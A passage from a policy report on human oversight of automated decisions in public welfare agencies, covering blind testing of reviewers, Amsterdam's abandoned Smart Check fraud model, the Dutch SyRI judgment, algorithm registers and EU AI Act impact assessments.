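Wrongful refusals usually deserve more weight, because a family that loses its benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while the state can often recover a mistaken payment. Wrongful payments can also hurt claimants who later have to repay them. The factor of three is only an example, and an agency should choose its own before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick one that makes its reviewers look good.

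### Noticing an error and acting on it

A detection rate of 30% doesn't show why reviewers miss the other 70%. The distinction that Langer and colleagues draw between the ability to recognise errors (sensitivity) and the readiness to report them (response bias) helps here. Both can be calculated from the detection rate d and the false override rate f:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

response bias = −½ × [z(d) + z(f)]

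Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewers in our example have a sensitivity of 1.12 and a response bias of 1.08. A positive response bias means that they want fairly strong evidence before they change anything. The model lets us estimate what would happen if the office changed only one of the two, again with software that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases:

| Reviewers | Detection rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
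|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 30% | 5% | 115 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to object | 50% | 13% | 167 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to object | 11% | 1% | 98 |
| Greater sensitivity | 50% | 5% | 95 |

Telling these reviewers to be more critical would lead to many more mistakes.

Reviewers' readiness to object also depends on the kind of error. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise and asked them to flag decisions that might involve gender discrimination. Participants were much readier to flag a decision when the harm was greater, as when the company denied a rise instead of granting one, but their ability to recognise discrimination changed only slightly. If reviewers correct more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, they may simply be readier to question refusals. The office can check this by including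 correct refusals among its test files and counting how many the reviewers change.

A reviewer may also be convinced that an output is wrong and still not change it. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat intervention, which depends on authority, willingness and the effort it takes, as a separate step from monitoring. An office could ask reviewers to note confidentially, for every file, whether they doubt the output. If they doubted 150 of the 200 wrong outputs and few of the right ones, yet changed only 60, the office would have the same problem as the Polish job centres, where staff distrusted profiles but accepted them anyway. If they doubted only 70, the main problem would be that they don't notice the errors.

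### What can go wrong with the tests

Reviewers may recognise a test file, for instance because the claimant has no history in other registers or never answers the phone. They may then take more care than usual, which makes the detection rate look too high. Research cited in *Blind testing in firearms* suggests that forensic analysts behave differently when they know they are taking a test. Before introducing blind test cases, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, studied how each of its sections receives and handles evidence (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Airports haven't fully solved the problem, since some planted images look unrealistic.

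The tests can also change how reviewers work. If the software is wrong in 100 of 10,000 real cases, adding 200 planted errors triples the total. People tend to miss things that rarely occur, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than in an ordinary month. An office can reduce this effect by spreading the planted errors over a longer period.

Some decisions have no agreed correct outcome, which Laux and Ruschemeier also see as a difficulty in proving automation bias. Two caseworkers may reasonably disagree about how much care a disabled person needs. An office should therefore have two officials decide some of the same cases, both working blind. If they disagree in 12% of cases, a 10% rate of disagreement with the software does not suggest that the software is worse than a human. An office can limit test files to clear errors, such as an overlooked exemption,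 but a good result is then weak evidence of how reviewers handle questions of judgement.

Cost is another obstacle. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such tests need people trained in empirical research and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They suggest testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. We would test important systems even where it does, because a checklist doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss.

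### Deciding before seeing the output

An agency can also use test files to try out improvements. It can introduce a change for a random half of its reviewers and compare the two halves. About 160 wrong test files in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 45%.

Much of the evidence comes from outside public offices. Researchers have tested early decisions and explanations in experiments with members of the public or clinicians. The figures on workload come from airport screeners at work. The support discussed here for training, protection and reasons comes mostly from observation and related research.

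Requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see an output can keep them from simply following it. *To Trust or to Think (2021)* found that measures that force people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation (2024)*, users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so an agency shouldn't drop the measure just because staff dislike it.

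A more recent online experiment is less encouraging about accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, while others got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. People given help exploring the evidence kept about the same standard of evidence as people who had no help. They also took longer per puzzle than people who saw only a recommendation (48.5 seconds compared with 28.9) and were no more accurate.

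Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output is most promising where they accept that output too readily. It could do harm among people like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who already ignored most of the advice and might hold to their own view even more firmly. The record also lets the office count how often a reviewer abandons a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong output.

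### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake if it names a fact she can check. For example, a caseworker who reads "No return flight recorded" would know to ask whether the person returned by ferry. The EDPS cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, and that people value them most when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

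Simple explanations can make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS describes a controlled experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles, people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without help, and the effect was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent this. The experiment didn't test whether people detect software errors, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

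Confidence figures help only if they are accurate. When a system reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten, and this should hold within each group of claimants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely check this and that people struggle to interpret uncertainty. An agency should therefore compare confidence with actual errors before it shows the figure to staff, and then test whether the figure helps them.

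### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

The Home Office's recommendation tool reportedly made it easier for reviewers to agree than to disagree. Asking reviewers to give a reason in both cases would avoid this. The earlier finding that accountability can reduce automation bias gives this approach some support.

Reviewers who must give a reason for every decision may write "agree with system" sixty times a day. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided. She would then write about six reasons a day and couldn't avoid giving them by agreeing with the system. Each reason should cite a fact from the file, so that a colleague can check whether she opened the file.

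### Caseloads, training and protection for staff

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. This supports regular breaks, but it is weaker evidence for smaller caseloads in a benefits office, where a case takes minutes and the reviewer has to read and compare documents. Extra time also helps only if the reviewer can use it to find out more. The British officials who had little beyond a travel match would not have found the missing ferry journey by studying that match for longer.

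Studies disagree on whether training reduces automation bias, but practice with real past errors seems more promising than a warning because it shows reviewers what wrong outputs look like. Training that contains only errors could make staff suspicious of everything, so it should include correct outputs too. The office should then measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones. The EDPS warns that a change in the software can make earlier training obsolete.

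Staff may also need protection when they override. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. This evidence comes from real officials and shows the harm of pressure, but it doesn't show how much protection would help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* recommends that overrides should not harm the careers of staff who have volume targets. An office could count a carefully reviewed file as more work than a quick acceptance, and judge a decision by what the reviewer could have known at the time. Protection mainly affects willingness to act, so it should help most where staff already recognise errors. Elsewhere it could also raise the false override rate.

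### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Software can also decide the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to an official. Suppose it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If the reviewers from our example saw only those 200, they would correct 18 of the 60 errors and spoil 7 of the 140 right outputs, leaving 89 errors across all 1,000 cases. If they reviewed every case, there would be 115. With the smaller set, they correct more errors than they introduce because errors are more common in the cases they receive.

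The other 40 errors pass without review. Software can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, as it did for the Swedish jobseekers whose benefit days had run out. The high-confidence decisions are also solely automated, so a public authority will normally need a law that permits them.

In a legal analysis, Sargeant and colleagues examine a related design, in which a person decides every case but doesn't see the software's prediction when that prediction is uncertain. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are scarce in the training data, so members of those groups would more often get a slower decision that depends on the individual official. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. They consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning, though they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions.

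Danish authorities already send cases with missing information or questions of judgement to officials, which shows that dividing work between software and officials this way is practical, but not that it catches the right errors. An agency that does the same should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases the software rates as high-confidence, without marking which they are. Otherwise it will have no way of noticing when the software starts to rate wrong decisions as high-confidence.

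## Audits, courts and other scrutiny of the whole system

Managers, politicians and judges can withdraw a faulty system, and they can ask for group figures and test results that a caseworker never sees. Even a reviewer who catches every planted error works on one file at a time and has no power to withdraw the system. Amsterdam's leaders abandoned a welfare model after a few months of live use, although the older process they returned to had its own biases.

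### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home, and her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

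In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnic origin. The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affected a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

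The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organisations, identifies two weaknesses in these data in its technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label also depended on the investigators' subjective judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices.

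### Testing and reweighting the model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports shows how much the verdict on the first model depended on the measure of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
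| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth. This can happen because the share of applications that merited investigation differs between the groups, at about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. When that share differs, making the groups equal on one measure generally makes them unequal on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

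By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers gave more weight to two groups of training cases: those of people with a Western nationality that merited investigation, and those of other people that did not. They gave the remaining cases less weight. This weakened the link between suspicion and whatever characteristics non-Western applicants tended to share.

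Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false positives, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

### The clients' council says no

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop in March 2022. City staff had first presented the plan to the council in late 2021.

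The council called it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud. It also considered processing every applicant's data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, and the city went ahead despite the council's objections. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

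Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting might make the model fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The bias would be harder to detect in smaller groups.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, which performed much worse than it had in tests. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

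The developers had trained the model on data in which suspicious cases were far too common, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the increase in investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 50 of 800 men and 61 of 800 women, the difference would also be 22%, but a gap at least that large would appear in more than a quarter of such pilots even if the model treated both groups equally.

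Accounts of the pilot conflict. openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, reports that false positives fell, that the model appeared to do better than the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports had detailed outcome figures that the city calculated for it, so its account of the model's performance deserves more weight. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis, since the sample was so small.

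Sources also disagree about the caseworkers' role. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the human screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, which was a serious flaw in the design.

### Why the city could stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was ending the pilot. It could continue only if the city was certain that the model did not discriminate, and the city could not be certain of this. The city council agreed to end the pilot in April 2024.

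The city had decided beforehand what the pilot had to show. De Koning described the approach as seeing whether the model would work, without assuming that it must. HMRC, by contrast, considered its Child Benefit pilot a success even though nearly four in ten of the families whose payments it suspended were entitled to the money.

Amsterdam also had results by gender and nationality from the start. The Dutch student grant agency obtained comparable figures only after journalists exposed the selection method it had introduced 11 years earlier.

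The city also did not yet depend on the model, so caseworkers could resume the screening they had done before. The Swedish employment service needed its software more because it had laid off 1,700 people. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is a lot for an abandoned project but small enough for a politician to write off.

Politics mattered as well. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm to the council. After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch politician had good reason to fear criticism for using one. A city without that history might have responded to the same inconclusive figures with another year of testing.

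### The case against stopping

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, objected that the city had in effect decided to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why we hold software to a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

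They have a point, because no screening method can meet a condition of certainty, and the caseworkers had already failed the city's own test. Like the caseworkers, the pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals. But the pilot gave no good reason to think that the model would be fairer or much more accurate, so there was little case for replacing the caseworkers.

We think the city was right to stop but should then have addressed the caseworkers' errors. It had tested whom they wrongly flagged and could have repeated the test every year while it changed their instructions or training. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

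### What the court could not check about SyRI

The city of Amsterdam gave outsiders several versions of the model. The Dutch state, by contrast, did not give outsiders the model behind SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law in force since January 2014 allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefit records. If the software and a subsequent analysis indicated a higher risk, the authorities received a "risk report" on the person, which they could use for up to two years.

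Civil society organisations and two individuals sued over the SyRI legislation. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how little the judges could establish about the software.

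The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court could not tell whether the state's description was correct, because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. The state argued that people would adjust their behaviour if it disclosed them.

The state explained that each indicator carried points, that less probable indicators scored higher, and that cases below a fixed total did not count as potential hits. It also said a government inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges could not examine the validation or trace the steps in the decision tree. They saw a risk that the software made biased connections, for instance with poverty or an immigrant background, especially because the authorities had used it only in "problem districts". They could not assess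 whether the state had done enough to prevent this.

The state also relied on analysts, who checked the cases the software had selected for false positives and false negatives. The court found this check insufficient because the method for the final selection was not public and the people concerned did not learn how it worked. Unless the authorities investigated them, they might never know that a risk report existed.

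The court held that the SyRI law lacked the safeguards needed to justify the intrusion, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated or picked the wrong people. The state's secrecy therefore weakened its own case, whereas in Gothenburg secrecy helped the authority, because a court left a parent to prove what was wrong with a school placement algorithm she could not inspect. The Dutch approach is better suited to software that only one side can examine.

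The SyRI judgment leaves room for keeping a model secret if other legal safeguards, such as a thorough independent review before each project, compensate for the lack of insight. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and did not require proof that SyRI was effective. They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR.

### Audit frameworks and algorithm registers

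Public auditors can examine software without waiting for a lawsuit. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, has a framework for assessing algorithms, and Amsterdam relied on it for Smart Check. The city also assessed the project's effects on data protection and human rights. Reviewing the paperwork in these ways can reveal gaps in preparation, but it cannot replace a live test. Smart Check still failed when the city tried it on real applicants.

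Amsterdam also answers to its own audit office. In a letter to that office in October 2023, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote that doing without algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable. The city stopped Smart Check the following month. That decision is compatible with the letter, and an authority that can tell which tools to drop is probably better placed than one that defends or rejects them all.

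Algorithm registers are public lists in which authorities describe their software. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data the model used, the assessments the city carried out, and the officials who would check each result. It also includes the city's claims, made before the pilot, that the model treats nearly all groups more equally than the old process did and judges applications better than staff do. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but gives no pilot results or reason for stopping.

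de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied what outsiders can learn from such an entry. They chose Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

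The Avola entry lists the program's data sources, the laws it implements and how to complain, and states that caseworkers make the final decision. It does not describe the conditions in which they decide. One participant suspected that time pressure, and having to justify any departure from Avola's advice, might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with it. The entry has a "Yes" for whether the city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but gives no details of who took part, when they did it or what they found.

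The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. Asked how it measured errors, the city had replied that they did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. It had no figures to support that answer because it did not track errors. The researchers found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, and the failures they describe are hypothetical. But even a successful freedom of information request would not have produced error figures for someone trying to show that the program was making mistakes.

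Registers can still be useful inside an authority, because staff have to find out what software they use before they can list it. For outsiders, the most valuable additions would be the latest error rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct, and the results of any pilot. Rotterdam's audit office found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and some critics would write registers mainly for ombudsmen, journalists and regulators. That seems sensible, since few claimants could do much with such figures.

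### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes a stricter rule for important decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to write a report that justifies the choice and gives evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish the report, and could use the algorithm only if the public or an elected body approved it.

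The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, humans should decide alone if the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Software can do most of the task when little discretion is needed and the algorithm is reliable. In mixed cases, humans should decide by default, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

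To produce the evidence, developers would test the algorithm with laypeople, then with the professionals who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring those professionals after launch, for example by checking whether overrides differ between racial groups. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the agency, whereas today a claimant or a campaign group usually has to show that oversight has failed.

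One objection is that testing would take too much time and staff. The Dutch tax administration has more than 100 selection tools, and a research team that needed three months for each would take more than 25 years to test them all. Green reduces this problem by limiting the rule to high-stakes uses, but someone still has to decide which uses those are, and a small town may have nobody who can run an experiment. Towns that use the same program could share a study if their reviewers work in similar conditions.

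Delay can also do harm. In the American child protection trial, children were injured less often when social workers could see a risk score, so each month of hearings before such a tool is introduced could mean more injuries. But without the researchers' test, officials would not have known that the score helped. An agency could limit delay and still test the tool by starting with a small, randomised pilot and letting its permission to use the tool expire unless the results are good.

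Smart Check's preliminary tests were promising, so a rule that relied on them alone would have allowed it. Green's burden of proof also applies only to new software, not to existing human decisions, which may be worse. An agency should have to report the error rate of its present process too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm is an improvement.

Public approval may also be weaker protection than it sounds. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the SyRI law passed parliament without meaningful debate, and some legislators later had trouble remembering their involvement. A majority may readily approve intrusive checks on welfare claimants if most voters never expect to be checked. In Amsterdam, the body that represented the people affected could advise the city but not stop it. We think Green's first stage, the evidence,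 is more valuable than the vote.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act meets part of this proposal. Under Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

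As with the Act's other oversight duties, the authority does not have to test whether its reviewers catch errors, and it does not need anyone's approval to go ahead. Green observed that none of the policies he surveyed, including the Act as proposed in 2021, required such tests before use, and the final text of the Act does not require them either.

In one respect, the Act requires more than the bare "Yes" in the Avola entry. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings. But police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public cannot see, and need not include the summary. A rule-based program like Avola would probably not be subject to either duty.

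de Troya and colleagues describe the Dutch version of the assessment as a tool for reflection and not a strict test of compliance. Officials who reflect honestly may well discover a problem in time. Those who have already decided to buy the system can write that a trained employee will review every result, as many authorities in this report have done.

### Who found the faults

The table below shows the time from each system's launch until someone established the fault or a legal challenge succeeded. Warnings often came earlier, as in the Dutch childcare benefits and student grant cases. Ordinary overrides did not expose the fault in any of these cases.

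People noticed faults quickly when they could see for themselves that a result was wrong. Faults that could be found only with figures for whole groups, access to the formula or legal powers mostly took years to discover. Smart Check was the exception, because the city had planned to look for such faults. The list leaves out systems whose faults nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than in the listed cases.

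| System | Who found the fault | How | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg school placements | Parents | They knew the real routes to school | At once |
| British Child Benefit travel checks | Families, journalists and HMRC | Calls, press enquiries and the effect of the missing payroll check | About 2½ months after the wider rollout began |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | The city | Group results from a live pilot | Less than a year |
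| Polish jobseeker profiling | Human Rights Commissioner and Constitutional Tribunal | A challenge to its legal basis | 4 years |
| British visa streaming tool | A migrants' rights charity | A legal challenge, which ended when the Home Office withdrew the tool | 5 years |
| SyRI | Civil society groups and a Dutch court | A human rights case | 6 years after the law took effect |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Data protection authority | An investigation into the use of nationality | 7 years |
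| OxRec | Dutch justice inspectorate | Running the formula with and without the defects | 7 years |
| Dutch student grant checks | Journalists, then auditors | Lawyers' case files, then group figures | 11 years |
| Swedish jobseeker decisions | The employment service's own officials | Letters that the computer failed to produce | Unclear |
| BOSCO | The transparency group Civio | Refusals of people who seemed to qualify | Unclear |
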